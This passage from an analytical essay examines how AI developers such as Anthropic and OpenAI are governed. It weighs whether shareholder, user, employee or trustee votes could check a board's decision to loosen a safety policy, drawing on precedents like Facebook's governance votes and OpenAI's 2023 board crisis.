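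Anthropic gets a similar result with a single Class F share, owned by the seven co-founders' company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing new stock can't dilute this share's 50.1% of the votes. All Class A shares together hold at most 49.9%, and the founders also own about 240 million of those each, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a fund of its own, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares. The founders' Class A shares would be about a tenth of these and would give them at least another 5% of the votes. That leaves other investors with at most about 45%.

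Anthropic's prospectus warns that Class A holders generally can't affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". Public shareholders have no say over the majority of the seats, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills, and the founders' votes fill only a minority.

The founders' company decides by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of its seven members are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. But if the founders can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and public investors could then decide who fills the minority seats. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely through this share. The share's terms don't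 guarantee that, but five of the seven would have to leave the founders' company before the share disappeared, and no rule requires them to.

The table shows who can decide the outcome of a board election at five developers.

| Developer | Who holds the votes | What other shareholders can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trust elects most directors, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Nothing, unless the founders are deadlocked |
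| Alphabet | Page and Brin, nearly 53% | Register a protest |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, roughly 60% | Register a protest |
| SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models | Elon Musk, a majority | Register a protest |
| Microsoft | No holder is close to a majority | Replace directors, if enough of them agree |

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholders also help to run the business or set its direction. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the two people who propose changes and one of the seven who decide how the founders vote. He can't choose the minority directors alone, but he and any three of his co-founders could. The political equivalent would be a prime minister who proposes a constitutional amendment and then, with three colleagues, casts more than half of the votes in some constituencies.

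Controlling shareholders can pass a proposal that most outside investors don't support, as votes on moving a company's legal home out of Delaware show. Cooley studied 26 proposals since 2024 to move to Nevada or Texas, of which 88% passed. Assuming that insiders voted all their shares in favour, average support among outside shareholders was 30% at controlled companies and 55% at the others.

Microsoft is the only company in the table for which the Swedish comparison holds up reasonably well. It has one class of voting shares, and its largest holders are fund managers with roughly a tenth of the votes or less. They could in principle vote out directors who had approved a loosening, but it is uncertain whether they ever would, since shareholders at large companies seldom vote directors out.

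### Pressure without defeat

A defender of the annual meeting could answer that directors can feel pressure without losing their seats. They care about their reputations and usually want to keep their seats on other boards, and a visibly poor result would embarrass them. The meeting would also come before the confirming vote, so directors would have time to react.

Some evidence supports this. Kumar and McGowan, who work for firms that advise companies on shareholder votes, report that investors increasingly use votes on directors to express concerns about other matters, including how a board oversees risk. Chairs of nominating committees get the lowest average support of any committee chairs, at 90.9%, which Marchis-Mouren and Lapore interpret as criticism of boards' composition and oversight. Companies also told them that much of the pressure in 2026 came in private, before anything reached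 a ballot. The investor Trillium threatened a campaign against the board of the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club after the company tried to leave Trillium's climate proposal off the ballot. The company put the proposal back, and Trillium later withdrew it, probably because the two had reached an agreement.

But BJ's gave way on an emissions request that cost it little. Delaying a model could cost a developer billions in revenue, and a board would presumably put up with more embarrassment to avoid that. Organised protests also tend to be small. Amazon, which develops AI models, left seven of 13 shareholder proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI. An investor group asked shareholders to oppose directors on the committee responsible, but those directors received 90% to 94% of votes in favour. Westcott prints these figures as votes against them, but this is clearly an error,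 because the surrounding text is about how little such campaigns achieved.

Newly listed companies seem especially well protected. ISS, one of the largest proxy advisers (firms that recommend to investors how to vote), opposed 36.2% of nominees at companies that had gone public since 2016, but nominees at those companies still averaged nearly 93% support. Cooley attributes this to concentrated ownership and to large investors who give young companies more time to change their governance.

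At a controlled company, the published totals can also hide how unhappy other shareholders are. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* reports 80.9% support for founder Larry Page at an earlier meeting, but much of that must have come from Page and Brin themselves. If they cast all their votes for him and turnout was about 91%, as it was in 2026, they supplied about 58% of the votes cast. Other shareholders supplied the remaining 42%, so the 19.1% cast against Page was about 45% of their votes, yet he easily kept his seat.

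Investors have asked companies with several share classes to publish separate voting results for each class, which would make such protests visible. Westcott reports that these requests received 17.3% support on average. In July 2026 Representative Sean Casten introduced a bill in Congress that would require separate results. A developer could also publish them voluntarily, and would have good reason to if it used the annual meeting as its intervening event. Its directors would then at least know, before the confirming vote, how many shareholders with no part in running the company objected.

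A vote on directors is an imprecise measure of what shareholders think of a looser safety policy. A shareholder may oppose a nominee over pay, poor attendance or too many other board seats, and a five-point fall in support does not show which. Shareholders also know little about whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Directors can learn from the meeting what investors think of them, but it probably wouldn't correct a director's misjudgment of the technical risk.

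### Shareholders who want looser rules

Shareholders may well want less caution than the old board did, although the case for a new board assumes that they might want more. They share in the profits of a faster release, and if something goes badly wrong, they can lose no more on their shares than the shares are worth, while other people bear the rest of the damage.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a looser safety policy would add $10 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $5 trillion of damage in total. On average, shareholders would gain $4.9 billion (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9), while society as a whole would lose $40.1 billion (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −40.1). Shareholders who followed their financial interest would vote for directors who favour the looser policy, even though this would be the wrong choice from nearly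 everyone else's point of view.

A large index fund with shares in an AI developer is in a different position because it also owns shares in banks, airlines and insurers, which a catastrophe would hurt too. In the example, loosening the policy loses money on average for the company's shareholders if the accident would also cost their other investments more than $490 billion, since 1% of that wipes out their average gain. Such funds therefore have a financial reason to be more careful than a founder or employee whose wealth is nearly all in the company. But they tend to leave strategy to management, and it is not clear that many of them do this calculation.

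Recent votes give little sign of demand for stricter rules. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 24 shareholder proposals about AI in the first half of 2026. Fifteen came to a vote and none passed. Proposals about energy, water, climate commitments and data practices received 10% to 22% support on average, while those asking for new oversight structures or broader responsible-AI governance generally received 0% to 4%. Founders' votes lower support at some companies, but not enough to change the conclusion. At a company with Alphabet's voting structure, where outside holders cast about 42% of the votes, total support of 4% would mean that less than a tenth of outside holders' votes were in favor.

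These results suggest that a board that loosened its policy would have little to fear from most of its shareholders, and that a director who resisted might not get much support from them either. The results don't show that shareholders wanted looser policies. Some investors probably thought the existing board was already handling the matter, or disliked a badly drafted proposal or the group that sponsored it.

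A confirming vote can't make a pending loosening more likely. The old board has approved the change, and under Anthropic's present rules that approval would be final. A second vote can only confirm the change or stop it, so even a new board that strongly favored it would just let it take effect a few months later.

Investors who want faster releases could elect directors who will later approve changes that the old board would have refused. They can already do this at any annual meeting, but a published proposal and a fixed date for the second vote would help both them and their opponents organise. At a widely held developer with a cautious board, the procedure might turn a little-noticed internal policy into an election issue and leave the board less cautious. A developer could reduce this risk by letting only the directors who approved the loosening, or their successors in the same seats,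 vote on confirming it, but that would not help once the new majority wrote its own proposal.

Founder control guards against this, and is meant to, among other things. Before the listing, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic wanted extra votes for its founders to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Outside investors can't replace the minority of directors whom the founders elect, whether those investors are impatient with a strict policy the founders want or worried about a looser one.

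## A vote on the change by shareholders, users or employees

A developer could keep its current board and let a larger group vote on whether to loosen the policy. This is closer to a referendum than to an election, because the voters decide a single question themselves.

A referendum allows less scrutiny and accountability than a board decision. Directors can question the staff, read confidential test results and send a proposal back for changes, while voters usually get a public text and a choice of yes or no. Unlike directors, voters also can't be removed for deciding badly.

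Shareholders, users or employees could plausibly vote on an AI developer's decision to loosen its safety policy. None of these groups is chosen the way a parliament is, so it matters who controls their membership.

| Question | Shareholders | Users | Employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes the second time? | Owners, by number of votes held | Account holders, one vote each | Staff, one vote each |
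| How did they get the vote? | They bought shares or received them as pay | They signed up | Management hired them |
| Can people join once the proposal is public? | Yes, unless the rules set an earlier cut-off date | Yes, unless the rules set an earlier cut-off date | Yes, if the company hires in the meantime |
| Can the proposers add or remove voters? | Not easily, but a proposer may hold many of the votes | In theory, but hardly enough to change a result | Yes |

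The voting rule, not the group voting, determines what happens if nobody confirms the change. American investment funds and Facebook have both held such votes, with opposite defaults.

### Policies that a fund can't change alone

Investors rely on a fund's stated policies, and the Investment Company Act of 1940 protects that reliance. Section 8 of the Act, codified as *Registration of investment companies*, requires a fund to state its policies on borrowing, lending, concentrating investments in one industry and several other activities. The fund must also list any other policies that only a shareholder vote can change, and any that it "deems matters of fundamental policy". Section 13 forbids the fund to depart from most of these policies unless its shareholders approve.

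The ban covers a fund's conduct as well as its written policy, so a fund that left its written policy unchanged but began buying what the policy ruled out would break the law. Anthropic's amendment clause applies only when the company changes the text.

The U.S. Code also defines the majority that a fund's shareholders need. A change passes with 67% of the votes present at the meeting, provided that more than half of all votes are present, or with more than half of all votes, whichever is less.

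| Votes present | 67% of those present | More than half of all votes | Votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Not available | 501 | Can't pass |
| 510 | 342 | 501 | 342 |
| 600 | 402 | 501 | 402 |
| 800 | 536 | 501 | 501 |

With 600 votes present, the holders of about 40% of all votes can approve a change. Up to a turnout of roughly 75%, attending but abstaining has the effect of a no vote, because it raises the number of votes present without adding support. If half the votes or fewer are present, the old policy stands.

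This default protects investors who don't pay attention, but the fund has to spend money soliciting votes even for changes that nobody opposes. The same majority applies to advisory agreements and some mergers, according to *Analysis of Fund Proxy Campaigns* by ICI, the fund industry's trade association. ICI has recommended changes to the system, partly to save money.

### Calling part of a safety policy fundamental

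An AI developer could copy this by declaring some commitments fundamental, such as its protections for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and leaving the rest to the board. It would then have to choose its most important commitments before it had a particular loosening in mind. That is better than letting management decide each time whether a revision is minor, although people could still argue about whether a revision touches a fundamental commitment.

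Unlike the fund rule, a safety policy is not backed by a federal statute. Section 141 of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the Code or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. A requirement for a binding shareholder vote would therefore probably have to be in the certificate. If it were only in the safety policy, the board could delete it.

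At a controlled company, the vote would also be easy to win. Where shares carry unequal votes, a majority under the Delaware Code means a majority of the votes, not of the shares. The Anthropic founders' company, with 50.1% of the votes, could pass the fund test alone even if every other stockholder attended the meeting and voted no. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do the same at Alphabet.

The vote would still have some use. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the vote would give the founders a veto over loosenings that those directors had approved. But the outside stockholders could not stop any loosening the founders wanted.

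### Leaving out the controlling holder

The obvious remedy is to exclude the controlling holder's shares from the count. Delaware companies already do this for some deals in which the controlling holder is on both sides. In 2011 Ronald Perelman's company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43.4% of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest, when the shares had last closed at $16.96. From the start, it made the deal conditional on approval by a committee of independent directors, who could refuse, and by a majority of the shares it did not own. Holders of about 28% of the company could therefore have blocked the deal. Holders of 65.4% of the minority shares approved it.

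Some shareholders sued anyway. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014), Justice Holland wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that judges should defer to the directors' business judgement if a controlling shareholder's buyout had both protections from the start. Without both, the defendants would generally have had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, though having one of them could shift that burden to the plaintiffs. The timing mattered because a controlling shareholder who has already promised a minority vote can't offer one late in the bargaining instead of a better price.

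The losing side argued that a minority vote was weak protection because investors will approve almost any deal that pays more than the market price, and speculators buy shares just to collect the difference. The courts replied that investors were free to decide for themselves what was fair. That is a good answer when the investors' own money is at stake, but a weaker one when other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake.

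Delaware has since relaxed these rules. In 2024 its supreme court still required both protections for any deal that gave a controlling holder a benefit out of proportion to its shares, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Under the statute as amended in 2025, which Counsel Stack reproduces, approval by either an independent committee or the disinterested stockholders protects most such deals from challenge. Only deals that take a company private still need both, unless the deal is shown to be fair. The stockholder vote now needs a majority of the votes cast rather than of all outside shares, and the company can add the condition as late as the day it submits the deal to stockholders. The court upheld the change in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported.

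Neither version of the minority vote would normally apply to a safety policy. The 2025 statute covers deals between a company and its controlling stockholder, and deals that give that stockholder a benefit the others don't share. A looser safety policy that makes the company more valuable raises the price of everyone's shares. A developer would therefore have to adopt a minority vote voluntarily, and the conditions of the 2011 deal would be a better model than the weaker ones in the statute.

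Even then, the device would be solving a different problem. Perelman wanted to pay a low price and the other shareholders wanted a high one, so excluding him from the vote removed the conflict of interest. When a developer loosens its safety policy, its founders and outside investors mostly share the same interests, which conflict with everybody else's. If the founders care more about the company's mission than the average investor does, excluding them could even make the electorate less cautious.

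### Advisory votes on AI

Shareholders at some companies already vote on AI oversight proposals submitted by other shareholders. At Apple's meeting in February 2024, 37.5% of votes supported a request by the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar request at Netflix won about 43% that June. At Amazon, a proposal for a new board committee on AI got about 10% that year. All three votes were advisory, so the boards could have ignored even a majority.

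Investors seem much more willing to ask for information than to change who oversees AI. The very low support for new oversight structures in 2026 fits this pattern. If shareholders had a binding vote on loosening a safety policy, they would probably approve most of what the board recommended. The vote might still help by forcing the board to publish its reasons beforehand, but a disclosure rule could do that with less effort.

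### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, after protests against its new terms of use, Facebook (2009) announced that users, a much larger group than shareholders, could comment on policy changes and vote on them if enough users were interested. The company kept decisions about the timing and launch of products for itself.

Facebook held a vote only if a proposed change drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result was binding only if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Facebook had 175 million such users, so a binding result needed 52.5 million votes, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?*

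| Vote | Users | Needed to bind the company | Votes cast | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | Nearly three quarters for the new policies | Adopted |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | Over 270 million | 342,632 | 87% for the old policies | New policies adopted |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | About 300 million | 668,872 | 88% for the old policies | New policies adopted |

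According to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, researchers called the first vote "democracy theatre" and suggested that it was meant to ward off criticism. Facebook's general counsel spoke of lowering the threshold, but the company never did. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications, acknowledged that the process had not changed since 2009, although the number of users had more than quadrupled. He added that regulators now provided a new layer of accountability. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* records that most voters opposed the new policies in the June vote and that Facebook adopted them anyway.

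In November Schrage proposed to end the votes. He argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over quality. His argument had some merit, because the trigger had stayed at 7,000 while Facebook grew. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that growth had made the trigger too easy to reach and the turnout requirement harder to meet.

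The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot, and this triggered one last vote. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing policies, which included the right to vote. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage noted that fewer than 1% of users had taken part, and the actual figure was below 0.07%. Facebook adopted the changes the next day.

Facebook's users could vote on the abolition of their own voting rights, and a confirming vote needs this protection against repeal. It made no difference, because Facebook could adopt the change if turnout was below 30%, and even a 1% threshold would have required about 15 times as many votes as users cast. By contrast, a fund that can't get enough shareholders to its meeting has to keep its old policy. Under that rule, Facebook could never have changed its policies with a 30% threshold, so it would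 have had a strong reason to choose a more realistic one.

Facebook could fairly reply that the few hundred thousand users who chose to vote did not represent a billion people. Those who vote on a privacy policy probably care about privacy more than most. A developer could avoid low turnout and this bias by inviting a random sample of, say, 1,000 users, paying them to hear the arguments, and letting them decide. If all 1,000 took part, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Someone outside the company would have to draw the sample and choose who presented the evidence.

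AI users would still be an odd group to ask, because they benefit from more capable models, and the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped cause it. A random sample of the public would better represent the people at risk and would be no harder to assemble.

The comments achieved more than the votes did. By June 2012 Facebook had processed over 150,000 comments and, by its own count, made dozens of substantive changes in response. In the last round it clarified its proposals on sharing information with affiliated companies and on privacy controls. A developer could get much of this benefit without a user vote if it published a proposed loosening and took comments for a few weeks before the board's confirming vote.

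### What employees know and what they own

Employees know much more about the models than most shareholders or users. Some of them run the tests, build the safeguards and see when an evaluation is cut short to meet a deadline. Since Anthropic shares its Risk Reports internally with few or no redactions, its staff could base their votes on information that the company can't publish. A safety researcher might also know that a proposed exception that seems harmless would remove the only check that had caught a particular fault.

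Employees have personal reasons for caution too. Many joined a developer because they worried about the risks of AI, and in a disaster they could lose their jobs, their reputations and the value of their shares. An employer that depends on scarce researchers also has to take their objections seriously, because they can leave for a competitor.

But many employees own a lot of stock. In the earlier example, loosening the policy would add 2% to a company's value but carry a 1% chance of destroying it. An employee with $2 million in shares would gain $19,600 on average (0.99 × 40,000 − 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 19,600). If losing the job as well would cost that person $1 million, the average gain falls to $9,600, so on purely financial grounds the employee should still vote for the change.

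Management also hires employees, sets their pay and can dismiss them. A secret ballot run by an outside firm would make it harder to punish those who voted no, but it would not stop the company from hiring people who already agreed with its approach. In a small safety team, managers might still guess who had voted no. And if only those with unredacted reports could vote, whoever decided who received the reports would also decide who could vote.

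Employees may trust their leaders more than the board. OpenAI's staff showed their power in 2023, when most threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Employee voting has a precedent among developers, since Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a vote on limited matters. But a vote on safety would test whether staff were willing to oppose the people they work for.

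Employees would probably disagree among themselves as well. In a company-wide ballot, sales staff and office managers would have the same vote as the people who test models for dangerous abilities, and might greatly outnumber them. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 300 work on safety. If 80% of the safety staff opposed a loosening and 70% of the others supported it, the change would pass with 67% of the vote (60 + 3,290 = 3,350), even though most of the people best placed to judge it had objected.

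It may therefore make more sense to let employees force a review than to give them the final decision. For example, if 20% of the safety staff objected in a secret ballot, the loosening could lapse unless people with no shares in the company approved it. With 300 safety staff, that would take 60 objections. A real concern could gather that many, but one aggrieved team of ten couldn't hold up every revision. The threshold would also grow with the staff, unlike Facebook's fixed threshold of 7,000 comments.

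## New trustees or foundation directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, can each replace directors on their company's board without asking ordinary shareholders. Either body could stand in for an electorate. The board would approve a looser safety policy and publish it. The trust or foundation would then gain new members, who would decide which directors to keep, and the board would vote on the policy again.

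In this arrangement the trustees act as the voters and the directors as parliament. New trustees therefore change the electorate, and they affect the second vote only if they then change the directors.

### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Lichtenberg explains that the trust's power comes from its Class T stock, now a single share with no expiry date. It lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The number of seats rose in stages after 2023. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, dates the trust's right to fill four of them to February 2026.

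The power to remove directors makes the trust more flexible than an ordinary electorate, which has to wait for election day. If Anthropic published a loosened policy after the first vote, the trustees could question the directors who had backed it and replace some of them within weeks, though they couldn't rewrite the policy themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's stock market filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

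Nobody outside the trust elects the trustees. Zinner reports that the existing trustees fill the five positions by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic has also said that the trustees choose new colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic". Notice and consultation let management argue against a candidate but not veto one.

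The trust's detailed terms were secret for three years. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and said that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions governing it. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement along with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

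Anthropic's board can't abolish the trust alone. The trust lasts until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it withdraws with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The trust's approval rights under the Responsible Scaling Policy are much less well protected. Its power over board seats would at least be a secure basis for a confirming procedure.

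### The seat that employees can contest

The trust has final say over only three of its four seats. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, if the trust nominates someone to this seat, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Zinner likewise found that the final prospectus requires extra approval for one of the four seats.

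Employees hold Class E shares for votes of this kind, and Rijo reports that those who leave for a competitor lose theirs.

The designated director's seat gives the trust its majority on the seven-member board, so it would decide a close dispute. Suppose all seven directors approve a loosening, and the trustees then try to replace their four directors with opponents of the change. They can replace three freely. If the nominating committee objects to the fourth removal and the employees agree with the committee, the designated director stays, and the loosening passes the confirming vote 4 to 3. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, which seems right for this seat.

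Management has a say in whether to start such a contest because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but controlled companies are exempt. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used the exemption to appoint her.

There is a reasonable case for the check, because the trustees answer to nobody and three of them could otherwise, in principle, hand the company to a board that its staff thought incompetent or reckless. The committee can only object, and the employees decide. But the check could also let someone who supports a loosening help protect a director who voted for it, and it leaves the final decision to employees, whom management hired and most of whom own stock.

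### Trustees and directors who changed in 2026

The trust and the board both gained and lost members during 2026.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, Zach Robinson leaves | |
| February | | Chris Liddell joins |
| April | | Vas Narasimhan joins |
| May | | Jay Kreps resigns, leaving a trust seat empty |
| June or July | Ben Bernanke joins | |
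| August | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic | |
| October | Christopher Stubbs joins, leaving one vacancy | |

Lichtenberg says Bernanke joined in June, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, says July. The other two trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah (the chair) and Richard Fontaine, served throughout the year.

Half of the trustees in office in November had therefore joined since the start of summer, a much faster turnover than the 7% a year at large listed companies. The board, however, had the same six directors from Kreps's resignation in May until at least late October. Version 3.4 of the safety policy, which narrowed the group of staff who receive unredacted Risk Reports, took effect on 8 July. If Anthropic had instead delayed that change until new trustees had joined and the board had voted again in late October, the same six directors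 would have voted both times.

The empty board seat mattered more than the new trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director before the listing: the stockholders elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The trust's directors had held four of seven seats for a few weeks in the spring, but with one seat empty they held three of six.

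Under the charter in force at the beginning of October, the chief executive could break a tie on the board, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could block a loosening of the safety policy even if the other three wanted it. With one of the trust's seats vacant, the same disagreement would end in a 3–3 tie, and the chief executive could settle it in favour of a change he had proposed. Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed, so this rule may have changed. Even without a tie-break, the trust's directors have no majority until it fills the seat.

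A developer could address this by suspending the confirming vote while any trust seat is empty. The trust would then have an indirect veto, because it could block a loosening by not appointing anyone. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to make loosening hard, but it would also encourage delay in filling a seat that the board needs for other work. Counting an empty trust seat as a vote against the loosening would address the same problem without stopping the vote.

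Cuéllar's move from the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer shows a different weakness. Trustees have no financial stake in the company while they serve, but nothing in the published summaries of their terms stops them from later taking a salary and stock from it. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hoped for an offer would have a reason not to annoy the people who could make it. A ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the trust would remove most of that incentive, but it would also put off some good candidates.

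### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, traces this power to a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that accompanied the company's October 2025 restructuring. No other shareholder fills any seats, and the arrangement as he describes it includes no staff vote.

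If new Foundation directors disliked a loosening, they could replace the whole company board before it voted again. But OpenAI's company board doesn't necessarily vote on such changes, because the April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves them to the company's leadership. The Foundation's new directors would therefore have to appoint company directors who would overrule or replace executives. New members of either board couldn't matter much unless OpenAI gave one of the boards a formal second vote.

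The two boards also share many members. When OpenAI restructured, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a director of both. People who sit on both boards would be deciding whether to keep themselves in office. Suppose seven of the Foundation's nine directors also sit on the company's board and have just approved a loosening. If two new people replace the other two, they can argue against the change, but they would need three of the seven to join them before they could remove anybody.

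OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. He is also a non-voting observer of the company's board. Observers can typically attend meetings and read board papers, so Christiano is well placed to learn about a proposed loosening early and raise it with the Foundation, where he has a vote. For a confirming vote, this is probably better than a seat on both boards, because he wouldn't have voted on the company's original decision. But his appointment doesn't give the Foundation's other directors the same distance from that decision.

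The Foundation owns 26% of the company, which gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. In the earlier example, where a looser policy gained shareholders $4.9 billion on average, a foundation with 26% of the shares would receive about $1.3 billion. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but a director who thinks about how many lives it could save may still find the looser policy attractive. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

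### What happened in November 2023

OpenAI has already had a rapid change of directors, an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes new directors will bring independent judgement.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation. It had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

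More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, the two sides agreed that he would come back. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

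The turnover was greater than in most elections. Two of the three directors on the new board had taken no part in the original decision and joined after it became public. The board even followed its normal rules, since a nonprofit without members fills its own vacancies. But the staff and investors effectively chose the outcome, and they had strong reasons to want a particular one. The new board would still have satisfied a rule that required only "new directors" before a second vote.

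A paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June argues from episodes like this that directors appointed to guard a company's mission can hurt investors and set back the mission. Its author pointed out that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors and several leading researchers who worried most about safety have left. He also said that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He may be right that the formal limits are similar, but Christiano's appointment three months later suggests that the departure of one group of safety-minded directors did not permanently close the board to others.

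The case also differs from a dispute over a safety policy because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. Employees lost a leader they admired, overnight and with hardly any explanation. A board that refused to confirm a loosening would leave the chief executive in place and could publish its reasons beforehand. The default would also help the board, because opponents of a pending loosening would only have to withhold their votes until it lapsed, whereas the directors in 2023 had to defend a drastic step they had just taken. It seems unlikely that 90% of a company's staff would threaten to resign over a biological-weapons threshold.

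Employees might revolt if a lot of money depended on the decision. If a refusal kept the company from releasing its next model, and employees expected to sell shares after the release, the pressure could be much like what OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Anthropic's Class E vote gives employees a formal way to oppose the trust on one seat, which may make an open revolt less likely. But employees could still threaten to leave, and trustees who remember OpenAI's experience will know that.

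### Choosing one's own successors

Co-optation has an advantage for a body that is supposed to resist commercial pressure, because any outside selector has interests of its own. Shareholders would tend to choose trustees who favour growth, and employees might choose people who liked their managers. A government could appoint political allies, or use its choice to punish a company for refusing a contract. Trustees with no stake in the company can ignore these groups when they choose a colleague, and they know better than most outsiders what the job requires. They can also keep the same purpose over many years, which suits a trust with long-term responsibilities.

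However, the arrangement depends heavily on who the first members were, because co-optation protects the initial choice, good or bad, from anyone who would like to undo it. Anthropic's founders took part in choosing the initial trustees. Kevin Frazier, director of a university programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

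A simple model shows how a board that fills its own vacancies can turn a narrow majority into a permanent one. Suppose three of five trustees favor looser safety policies and two favor strict ones. Each year one randomly chosen trustee leaves, and the other four choose a replacement who agrees with the majority among them. If they are split 2–2, they toss a coin.

There is a two-in-five chance that a strict trustee leaves first. The remaining four are then 3–1 in favour of looser policies, so they choose another sympathetic trustee, and the split becomes 4–1. From that point, no single departure can ever restore the strict side, because at least three of the four who remain will always be sympathetic. If a sympathetic trustee leaves first, which has a three-in-five chance, the others are tied and the coin decides which side has the 3–2 majority. Let *p* be the probability that the side now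 in the majority ends up in permanent control. Then

*p* = 2/5 + 3/5 × (½*p* + ½(1 − *p*)) = 2/5 + 3/10 = 7/10.

So a one-vote lead today becomes lasting control 70% of the time, even though every trustee eventually leaves. Under the same assumptions, neither side could ever lock in its majority if an outside selector chose replacements by coin toss. Real trustees don't divide so neatly, and many probably choose colleagues for their competence or reputation without asking about their views on safety thresholds. But the model shows why annual terms and steady turnover don't guarantee fresh judgement.

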